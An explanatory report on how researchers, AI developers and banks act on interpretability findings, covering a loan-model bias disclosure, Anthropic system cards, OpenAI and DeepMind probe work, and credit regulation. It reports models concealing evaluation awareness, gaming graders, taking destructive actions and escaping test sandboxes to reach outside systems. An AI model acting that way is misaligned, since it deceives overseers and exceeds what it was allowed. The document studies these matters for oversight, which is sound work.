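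Most of these checks take days. Removing the signal from the model's activations and properly testing the effect may take longer, but the researcher shouldn't wait for that before sending the first letter, as long as they state in it what is still unknown.

Researchers should state the finding's scope in a plain-language page for the bank and a technical file for the developer. On the page, they should say that the model can infer ethnicity from a postcode, that nobody has yet shown whether this affects the bank's decisions, and how the bank could find out. The file should include the error rates, the exact test conditions and the code. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model's version and how the reporter had accessed the model, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

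Both the bank and the developer should receive the report. The developer can't change the bank's copy, so telling only the developer, as is usual in software, wouldn't be enough. At the bank, the report should go to the people responsible for checking its models or for fair lending, since a report sent to customer service may never reach them.

The researcher should report the finding privately to both the developer and the bank, and tell each that the other has the report. The researcher should ask specific questions, such as whether the bank gives the model postcodes and whether the developer will put a warning on the download page. If the developer offers to discuss the finding under a non-disclosure agreement, the researcher should refuse any terms that would prevent further warnings to the bank, the regulator or other lenders.

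**Set a deadline.** No standard timetable exists for findings of this kind. The one below is a suggestion.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the report to the bank and the developer, with the dates below |
| 14 | If either has not replied, the researcher writes again to a named person |
| 30 | If the bank has not agreed to test its system, the researcher sends the report to the financial regulator |
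| 45 | If the developer has still not replied, the researcher publishes |
| 90 | The researcher publishes in any case, with any replies from the companies |

The longer the delay, the more applicants may be refused loans because of the signal. As an invented example, suppose the bank screens 2,000 applications a month and, if the signal matters, 1% of applicants are refused a loan because of it. A delay of 90 days would then affect about 60 people, and a delay of 45 days about 30. If there is only a one in ten chance that the signal matters, the expected numbers are six and three. These figures cover one bank, and the researcher doesn't know how many others use the model.

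If the developer doesn't answer, researchers should publish sooner. The quiet period gives the developer time to investigate and prepare a warning, and it serves little purpose if the developer is doing neither. But silence doesn't show that the finding is right. The developer may have missed the email, or its lawyers may have advised against replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a concern among legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue its developer.

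The bank can take its own precautions in the meantime. The researcher can reach other lenders by asking the website that hosts the weights to display a warning, and by submitting the finding to a public database that accepts reports of hazards. The regulator could also ask the lenders it supervises whether they use the model. If the bank is the one that doesn't answer, the regulator matters more, because nobody else in the case can make the bank act.

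The researcher should publish the finding and name the model, so that other users can check their own systems. The paper should not accuse the bank of discrimination, because the researcher has never seen the bank's decisions. It should include the tests that found no effect as well as those that did. If the researcher has found instructions that make the model treat ethnic groups differently, the paper can report that they exist without printing them.

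If later tests show that the signal has no effect on lending, the researcher should publish that too and tell everyone who received the original report. Otherwise, the bank might keep paying staff to review applications unnecessarily.

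## When do developers act on what they find in their own models?

Unlike the loan researcher, who has to persuade other people to act, a developer that finds a fault in its own model can act on it directly. It controls the weights and the training data, and it decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. A delay or a repair is least disruptive before release, when no customer depends on the model yet. Developers can also look earlier than anyone else, during training, when they can still change what the model learns. They are therefore the natural ones to act first when something goes wrong inside a new model.

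Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the developer whose actions are easiest to check. With each model it publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and their results. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), such tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should focus on. Since 2025, the cards have also described what the company's researchers found inside the models. Those findings have led to closer monitoring and changes in training, but it is hard to identify a release decision that depended on one.

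### A finding that changed the training

Many of the findings concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when somebody is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Sometimes the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Otherwise, researchers have to look for signs of this recognition in its activations.

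Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers used SAEs to look for matching features inside the model. They found features for "fake or suspicious" content, among others, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. They then suppressed such features and reran some tests. According to the system card, the model misbehaved more often in some of these tests, so recognising them accounted for part of its good behaviour. The experiment provided causal evidence, which the loan researcher still lacks. Anthropic published the result and released the model.

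Anthropic acted on the finding when it trained Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. It removed parts of the training process that it suspected of increasing test awareness, but this only partly worked. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker quotes Anthropic's statement that the model's remarks about tests became more frequent during training and ended at levels similar to Sonnet 4.5's. At the start of a much smaller training run, the speaker's own team removed every example that showed test awareness, but the awareness came back.

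Anthropic had a finding and the power and will to act on it, but it still couldn't remove the behaviour because it only suspected which parts of the training were responsible. Knowing where a model represents something doesn't tell a developer which examples taught it, which the developer needs to know before retraining.

### How much did the internal findings count for Mythos Preview?

Anthropic monitored activations while training Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the model's system card, an automated system identified SAE features for concepts such as deception, test awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). It then periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged some.

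The internal analyses found things that the model left out of its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the summary, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered, without writing it down, that it might be in a test. *Section 4a* adds that it occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work, and tried to obscure what it was doing, also without writing this down. Counting the model's written remarks about being tested would have been a poor substitute for these analyses, because Anthropic attributed a rise of about 30% in such remarks since Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to more refusals and different phrasing.

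Anthropic's decision not to put Mythos Preview on general sale is a useful test of how much these findings counted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the main reason was its skill at cyberattacks. It could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. The company called it the best model it had trained on alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, "by essentially all available measures", but found the rare exceptions very concerning.

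The cyber results were enough to justify withholding the model, so that decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done about the internal findings alone. The company's own use of the model is better evidence. Anthropic worried most that a misaligned model might interfere with the company's systems and research, and it could have reduced that risk by restricting internal use. Instead, it made an early version widely available inside the company on February 24, after a 24-hour alignment review, and then used the model heavily.

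Anthropic's review was new, and it is an example of a developer requiring itself to check before acting. But the company introduced it because early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, before it had finished analyzing the model's internals. The system card also describes problems in Anthropic's safety processes that the company discovered only after using the model internally.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses evidence from model internals to support a conclusion that rests mainly on other evidence. It assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. On the first question, Anthropic cites evidence from its alignment audit, trial use, training data, earlier models and tests of covert abilities. It mentions interpretability when discussing its earlier models, saying that the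 "limited" amount of such work it had done was a further reassurance. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models.

### Warnings before the July incidents

Anthropic's next findings concerned reckless behaviour. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such a claim usually depends on how accurately researchers have labelled the features involved. If the claim is right, explaining the rules to the model more clearly won't solve the problem, because the model already represents the action as a violation and takes it anyway.

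The card also reported that the model did a significant amount of reasoning about tests and grading, and did not always write it down. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company that summarised the card, gives figures for coding tasks in which the model had a high risk of gaming the grader. About 24% of those training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was trying to exploit the grading. This affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code itself.

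Then in July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards.

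In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as the reason. Evidence of the tendencies was published before July, but the company changed its rating and announced new precautions after models had entered real computer systems.

This is partly reasonable, because a break-in shows that a tendency can cause harm under real conditions, which finding a feature inside a model can't do. The models also got online because somebody had misconfigured a test environment, and no examination of their activations would have revealed that. But a developer that knows its model will break rules to finish a task has a good reason to check that the test environment is closed, especially when it has switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, as Anthropic had.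 The findings did show that a mistake in the setup would be dangerous. Anthropic may have taken precautions that it never published, but if so, they weren't enough to keep the models offline.

### What does 43% mean?

By November 2026, Anthropic had a more detailed measure of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method and results from the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the tools' readouts contain no sign of test awareness, 2 to 5 means the signs are weak or have no connection with anything the model does, and 6 or higher means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

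Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos Preview's 29% isn't comparable with these figures, because that measure counted transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it called the model its most aligned to date on the automated behavioural audit. A later measurement showed that test awareness had shaped a choice in nearly a third of the model's audit transcripts. Its good scores may be genuine, but they don't show how it would have behaved in those cases if it had believed the situation was real.

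cheema makes two complaints about the 5.2 card. One is that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common test awareness is. The other, more serious complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of audit transcripts, a figure invented for the example, and that test awareness shapes its choices in 43% of them. Several true rates are possible:

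- If the awareness changes only the wording of its answers, the rate outside tests is still 2%.
- If it never misbehaves when it is aware, but would otherwise behave as it does in the remaining 57% of cases, the rate is 2% ÷ 0.57, or 3.5%.
- If it would have misbehaved in every one of the 43%, the rate is 45%.
- If it takes more risks when it thinks that nothing is real, the rate is below 2%.

The 45% figure is very unlikely, but the 43% result alone can't rule it out. The 3.5% figure may be too low, because it depends on the cases being otherwise alike. Mythos Preview showed clear written signs of test awareness mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one where the model was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. Those may be the cases where a model is most likely to misbehave.

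Anthropic has the tools to narrow this range. It suppressed test-awareness features in Sonnet 4.5, and its card for Mythos Preview includes a section on inhibiting them. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open-weight models, used a linear probe to find activations related to test awareness, then steered models towards or away from it and measured their performance on safety tasks. Suppression experiments, like steering experiments, need a control that suppresses random features just as strongly.

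Outsiders can get part of the answer without seeing any activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence could also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, the experiment found a large change in behaviour of the kind that cheema wanted Anthropic to measure.

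Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. This let Anthropic respond to the model's dangerous skills by restricting who could use them. Both versions share the model's test awareness, and no similar restriction exists for it. Anthropic's visible response to the 43% result was to disclose it and, as cheema acknowledges, to accept that it reduces confidence in the model's safety.

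### Internal evidence in the August risk report

System cards describe one model at a time. Anthropic's risk reports ask whether its models as a whole could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the case on misalignment as eight claims. None of the eight is directly about a model's internals. Such evidence bears mainly on Claim 3, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of argument support that claim:

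- earlier Anthropic models make it unlikely
- experience with deliberately harmful training processes makes it somewhat unlikely
- the training that these models received makes it somewhat unlikely
- the alignment assessment makes it unlikely

The company's system cards treat work on model internals as part of the alignment assessment, so it contributes to the last of these.

Four modest arguments together make a strong case only if they would fail for different reasons. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent arguments would cut them by a factor of 81, but only by 27 if two of the four relied on the same evidence. The first and last arguments both depend on the absence of warning signs in models that may have recognised tests, so a model that hid its aims during tests would undermine both. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that test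 awareness may be more common than it believes.

The strongest reason for a developer to invest in internal evidence is that behavioural tests can mislead when a model's output is tailored to the test. A readout of activations can also be wrong, but usually not for that reason, so it is a more independent check on behavioural tests than another behavioural test would be.

The rest of the argument makes Claim 3 more important. According to Claim 6, Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if hidden misalignment of this sort existed, so the company is relying mainly on the misalignment not being there. For faults it knows about, it has more confidence in its safeguards and can accept weaker evidence.

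### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's best-known work in this area builds on the discovery that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran an SAE on GPT-4o before and after such training. Some features became much more active, and they called the most important one a "toxic persona". In the model's original training text, this feature responded to passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters.

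OpenAI's researchers then showed that the feature affected behaviour. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour. A developer can therefore watch for the feature as a warning sign during training and repair a misaligned model with little extra data. This is better evidence for action than most of the repairs discussed earlier provide, though the researchers had caused the fault themselves and knew what had gone wrong. The paper is about research models and describes no release that OpenAI stopped or delayed because of the feature.

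Google DeepMind has gone further in putting internal readouts to everyday use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect when people try to use the company's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs often failed on very long ones, where a harmful request may take up a tiny part of the text and get lost in an average over the whole. The researchers designed probes that handle long inputs better, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on versions of Gemini that the public uses.

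Probes appeal to companies largely because they cost little to run. The model already computes the activations that a probe reads, so the probe adds very little work. A company can run it on every request and send only the suspicious ones to a larger, more expensive model to check. Suppose the larger model costs 1 unit per request, the probe costs 0.001, and the probe flags 2% of requests. Together they cost 0.021 units per request, about 98% less than running the larger model on every request. But attacks that the probe misses never reach the larger model, so if the probe catches 95% of attacks and the larger model recognises 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%.

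This is probably the clearest example of a developer acting on internal readouts. It concerns misuse, which is easier to act on than a model's own faults. Engineers can write examples of harmful requests and label them correctly, which they can't do for a model's hidden aims. A false alarm means that one request is refused or delayed, whereas a false alarm about a whole model could stop a release. The probes also check for misuse by customers, so the company can act on the results without concluding that anything is wrong with its own product.

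Anthropic publishes more about what it finds, but it doesn't necessarily find more or act less. A company that published nothing would leave no public record of failing to act. OpenAI, Google and Meta did take part with Anthropic in a 2026 pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

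### The developer as its own judge

When Anthropic studies one of its models, it builds the tools, interprets the results, decides whether to release the model and writes the published account. It also earns money from the release. Every stage involves judgement. For the 43% result, the company defined the scale and chose to report the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. A cut-off of 8 would have given the same figure or a lower one. Even when acting in good faith, people who have spent months on a model may accept an innocent explanation more readily than an outsider would.

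Some of the checks on the company's judgement also depend on the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, but their only source was Anthropic's own report. The August report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude is not a disinterested party.

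The first argument for leaving the work to insiders is speed. No outside body could have received access to Mythos Preview, learned to use Anthropic's tools and completed a review in the 24 hours before internal use. Monitoring activations during training is even harder for outsiders, because it would give them a detailed view of the company's training methods, some of which Anthropic redacts from its published risk reports.

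Developers have also published information that reflects badly on them. In the April risk update, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It first said that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but in a later version of the update it claimed only a path to "significant improvement" on the faults it had identified. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the reports but came to welcome them because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He has to assume that the company isn't leaving out the worst information, which readers can't check. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, co-founder Daniela Amodei says of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

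Speed and access are good reasons to let a developer examine its model first and restrict it on its own judgement, but much weaker reasons to let it release the model on its own judgement. A developer that has to stop a training run tonight can't wait for a second opinion, but it can usually get one before a release planned for next month. Its conflict of interest also tempts it to release too early. A developer should therefore need less evidence, and less agreement from others, to hold a model back than to release it.

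### Saying in advance what would stop a release

A developer can limit its own discretion by stating, before it sees the results, which result would stop a release. Once the results are in, there will nearly always be a reason to think a bad result is less serious than it looks, and sometimes that reason will be right.

Anthropic's existing promises are mostly about reporting. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models, requires it to publish regular risk reports and, if it releases a significantly more capable model, to explain how that model changes the analysis. It could keep both promises while releasing a model with any amount of test awareness. The explanation may also come late. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it said the sabotage risk report would follow shortly, so people outside the company couldn't use the published version to question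 the launch. The most restrictive release decision in this record was to hold back Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the policy hadn't required it to do so.

The policy includes thresholds for some dangerous capabilities, but outsiders can find it hard to tell how close a model is to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the new model's results on biological weapons didn't cross the threshold, but asked what higher number would have. Anthropic can also change the thresholds. By August, it had updated two of them since its previous risk report, one for biological and chemical weapons and one for the automation of AI research. It may have had good reasons, since early thresholds are often badly drawn. But a limit does little to constrain a company that can change it shortly before reaching it.

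For an internal finding, a commitment would need to be far more specific. The table gives an example for test awareness, with invented figures.

| Part of the commitment | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The rate of serious misbehaviour with test-awareness features suppressed, minus the rate with random features suppressed |
| Limit | The developer must show that the difference is below 3 percentage points |
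| Consequence | No release outside the company until a new version passes |
| Repeat test | Use at least one detector that played no part in training the new version |
| Publication | Publish the result before release, whether or not the model passes |
| Changes | Announce any change to the limit 90 days before it applies |

The wording of the limit matters as much as the number. Suppose the model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts with test-awareness features suppressed and in 3% with random features suppressed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points with 1,000 transcripts in each group, and from −1.8 to 5.8 points with 200. If the rule blocked a release only when the interval excluded zero, it would block this one after the larger test but not the smaller one, so the developer would benefit from testing less. The rule in the table requires the whole interval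 to lie below 3 points. It blocks the release in both cases, and the developer has a reason to run a larger test to narrow the interval.

Some people will object that interpretability is too immature to support fixed limits. A feature may not represent what its label suggests, and suppressing it may break something else. A fixed limit could then block a safe model or, worse, lead everybody to trust a dangerous one. A developer might also stop looking for features that could delay its products, or train the model until the detector stopped flagging it.

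These are good reasons not to base the whole decision on one number, but they don't justify making no commitment. A poor result could trigger a milder response than cancelling the release, such as a two-week delay, a second test by different methods and a written explanation from a named executive. The commitment also has to include running the test, since otherwise the easiest way to keep it would be to skip the test. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on misalignment risk to prepare for obligations that its policy might later impose. It could try out the test-awareness rule in a similar way, by running it privately on two or three models, checking how often it would have stopped one wrongly, and then publishing it with a start date.

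If no result would have changed the decision to release Mythos 5.2, measuring its test awareness had no value for that decision, though it may still be useful for training the next model. Stating a limit in advance would at least show whether any result could change the decision. A developer that publishes its weights, like the one in the loan case, has to apply the limit before the first download, because it can't stop the release after that.

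## What can deployers do about a model they did not build?

The bank in the loan case had no say in how the developer trained the model, but it decides which applications the model reads, what instructions come with them and how the answers are used. It can therefore protect applicants even from faults it can't repair. Explaining its decisions may be harder because other companies often hold the records it would need, though the law places most of the duty to explain on the bank.

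### Hosted model or downloaded weights

Suppose a second bank also screens loan applications with a language model, but sends the applications to a supplier that hosts the model. This bank can see the model's recommendations but not its activations. The table compares its options with those of the bank in the loan case, which runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

| Option | Bank using a hosted model | Bank running downloaded weights |
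|---|---|---|
| Test the outputs | Yes, though the supplier may change the model afterwards | Yes, and the tested version stays the same |
| Examine activations | Only if the supplier agrees to do it | Yes, if it has or hires the skill |
| Change the model's behaviour | Through instructions, inputs and any fine-tuning the supplier sells | Also through steering and retraining |
| Send cases to staff | By simple rules, such as "every refusal" | Also by a probe's score |
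| Restrict uses | Yes | Yes |
| Keep records | Its own inputs and the answers, plus whatever the supplier passes on | Everything, including the weights |
| Switch to another model | New contract and new tests | New download and new tests |
| Stop | Yes, if staff or an older system can take over | The same |

The bank with the weights can investigate a fault much better, but the two banks have nearly equal power to protect applicants. The bank without the weights can also test whether postcodes affect recommendations by submitting each application twice with different postcodes.

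Hosted models often give different answers to the same question, so the bank first has to measure how often the recommendation changes when the application doesn't. Suppose two runs of the same application disagree 3% of the time, and the model refuses a further 1% of applicants because their postcode suggests a certain ethnicity. If the bank tests 2,000 applications, chance should produce about 60 disagreements, 30 in each direction. The postcode effect would add about 20 in one direction, for a split of 50 to 30. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. With 300 applications, the expected split is 7.5 to 4.5, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

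If the test finds an effect, either bank can withhold postcodes the same day. It should then test other details that might reveal ethnicity, such as the applicant's university. It can also send cases to staff. If the bank with the weights refers only the applicants whom its probe places in the affected group, it will be treating people differently by inferred ethnicity, which may itself be illegal. Referring every refusal avoids this problem but takes more staff time.

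Switching models is slow and may not help, because the new model may also link postcodes with ethnicity. Stopping use of the model works immediately if the bank can still process loans without it. In its letter on *Guideline E-23*, Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), says it expects firms to keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period as a possible fallback. A bank that has dismissed its lending staff and deleted its old scoring system can't credibly threaten to stop using the model.

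### Interpretability at Barclays

Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, explored what a bank could do with access to a model's internals. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they tried several interpretability methods on financial tasks, using Google's Gemma models and GPT-2, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2019. The trade publication Risk.net published the paper in September 2026. Tatsat and Shater believed it was the first work of its kind in finance, though *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had covered similar ground ten months before their preprint.

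One of their experiments concerns loans. Tatsat and Shater wrote a few sentences containing bias about gender, marital status or ethnicity, and looked for SAE features that were consistently very active on them. For any new text, they then calculated a "bias ratio", the share of these features among all the features active. A text above a chosen threshold went to a person for review. They give five examples:

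| Text | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single mother with irregular income is a high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
| Men in an age group repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| Loan refused because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | Flagged |
| Applicant has a stable job and a good credit score | 0.283 | Passed |
| Assessment used income and the debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Passed |

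Five sentences are far too few to estimate error rates, and a search for the words "mother" and "female" would have flagged the same three. The test also detects biased language in a text, whereas the loan case requires checking whether the model's recommendation depends on a protected characteristic. The loan applications never mention ethnicity, so they could all pass even if the model was using postcodes as a stand-in for it.

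In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater steered Gemma-2B as it labelled financial statements. People had sorted the statements into five categories, from very negative to very positive, according to what each meant for a company's financial health or ability to repay debt. Of the statements people had rated very positive, the model without steering labelled 654 correctly and 769 as only somewhat positive. When Tatsat and Shater strengthened a feature related to credit risk, correct labels rose to 953 and these errors fell to 473.

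That is a large improvement, but steering may not have been necessary. The human labellers had used debt or financial health as their standard, but the prompt asked the model to rate each sentence's sentiment without mentioning either. Steering may have supplied the missing context, but one more sentence in the prompt might have done the same. The researchers report neither a comparison with such a prompt nor a test with a random feature.

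Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that real financial systems make little use of these methods so far. They also warn that identifying an important part of the model doesn't always reveal how a factor such as a credit score influenced the decision. Their work shows that a bank's own staff can use the tools on small open models, which had been in some doubt, but it gives no evidence yet that doing so improves lending decisions.

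### European duties to explain and oversee

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It divides duties between the "provider", who develops the system, and the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its limits | December 2, 2027 |
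| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | December 2, 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint trained overseers with real authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to people it adversely affects | August 2, 2026 |

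The first three articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before that. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain all three articles. Article 86 is in a different chapter. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any remaining provisions that the regulation did not postpone began to apply on August 2.

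Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right may have less effect at first than its start date suggests, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring. Until a court decides, a bank would be unwise to rely on the postponement.

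The bank in the loan case may also have more duties than it expects, because under Article 25 a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. The bank turned the developer's text-writing model into a credit-scoring system, so it would probably have to meet Articles 13 and 14 as well as Article 26. Cobbe and colleagues had warned about this shift of duties in the 2021 draft. The final Act eases the burden on the new provider by requiring the original provider to cooperate, unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

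An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. Where an exception allows such decisions, for example because a contract requires them, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

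In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

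The Court suggested that it could be a sufficient explanation to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A list of active SAE features would probably be insufficient, because few applicants could understand it. A statement such as "with an income £3,000 higher, the system would have recommended approval" might be enough. To make that statement truthfully, the bank has to rerun the application with a different income, using the same model and settings.

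### Rules in the United States and Canada

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or how to obtain them. Lenders can't just cite an internal policy or a low score. Under the official commentary, they must give the reasons they actually used, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see why those reasons are relevant. So if a postcode was a principal reason, the stated reasons must include it, which might reveal the problem.

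The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't avoid this duty because their algorithms are too complex. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on those circulars. A bank that uses a language model can easily breach it by accident, because the model can produce a fluent reason that had no effect on its recommendation. The bank should test the reasons it gives. If the letter cites a short employment history, the bank can lengthen the history and run the application again. An approval would confirm the reason. A second refusal could mean that the history didn't matter, or that another factor was enough by itself to cause the refusal.

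US banks have much less guidance on how to manage their models. In April 2026, three US agencies issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies consider it sound practice for banks to understand a supplier's model, including its design and development data, and to keep checking its results. They also mention interpretability measures as a practical way to assess some models. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover the language models in either bank, and both banks have to choose their own controls.

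The guidance is also optional. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies withdrew several older documents at the same time, including 1997 guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that banks' AI operates safely.

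Canada takes the opposite approach. From May 1, 2027, OSFI's guideline will apply to all models, including AI, at every bank and insurer it regulates, in proportion to their risk. During the consultation, firms asked OSFI several questions about models they didn't build:

- Some asked how they should govern suppliers' "black box" models. OSFI replied that it expects every institution to have a framework for governing all third-party models, and made no exceptions for these.
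- Others asked what to do when a supplier won't share enough documentation. OSFI replied that each institution must make sure it gets adequate documents.
- Firms also asked for time to validate a supplier's update after it had gone live. OSFI refused a general grace period, though firms may allow limited, specific uses before validation is complete.

The last answer matters most to a bank that uses a hosted model, because if the supplier replaces the model overnight, the bank may be using an unvalidated one.

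The case for the American approach is that rules written for today's models could soon be out of date, and that banks remain answerable for unsafe practices anyway. Firms told OSFI, with some justification, that they have little control over third-party models, but they do control which models they buy. A rule that holds banks responsible even for models they don't control gives them a reason to ask for documents before signing, while they can still choose another supplier. A small bank may have little bargaining power even then, and Barry Sookman, in *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions*, expects the guideline to further complicate already complicated contracts. In October 2026, Chouiekh reported in *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* that OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks because of frontier models and autonomous agents.

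### Missing records

European law increasingly specifies who must explain a decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) attributes this to the number of companies involved. A decision may depend on a model, a software product built on it, outside data, business rules and a member of staff, with different organisations in charge of each. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, retrieved documents, the configuration, the thresholds or the processing that turned the answer into a result.

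Suppose the second bank refused an applicant in March, and the applicant asks in September whether a different postcode would have helped. The bank has only the application and the word "decline". The supplier replaced the model in June, and someone at the bank rewrote the instructions in July. The bank can run the application on the new model with the new instructions, but that would show how the current system decides, not why the applicant was refused in March. Unlike the firm in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which had the explanation and didn't want to reveal it, this bank may be willing to explain its decision but unable to.

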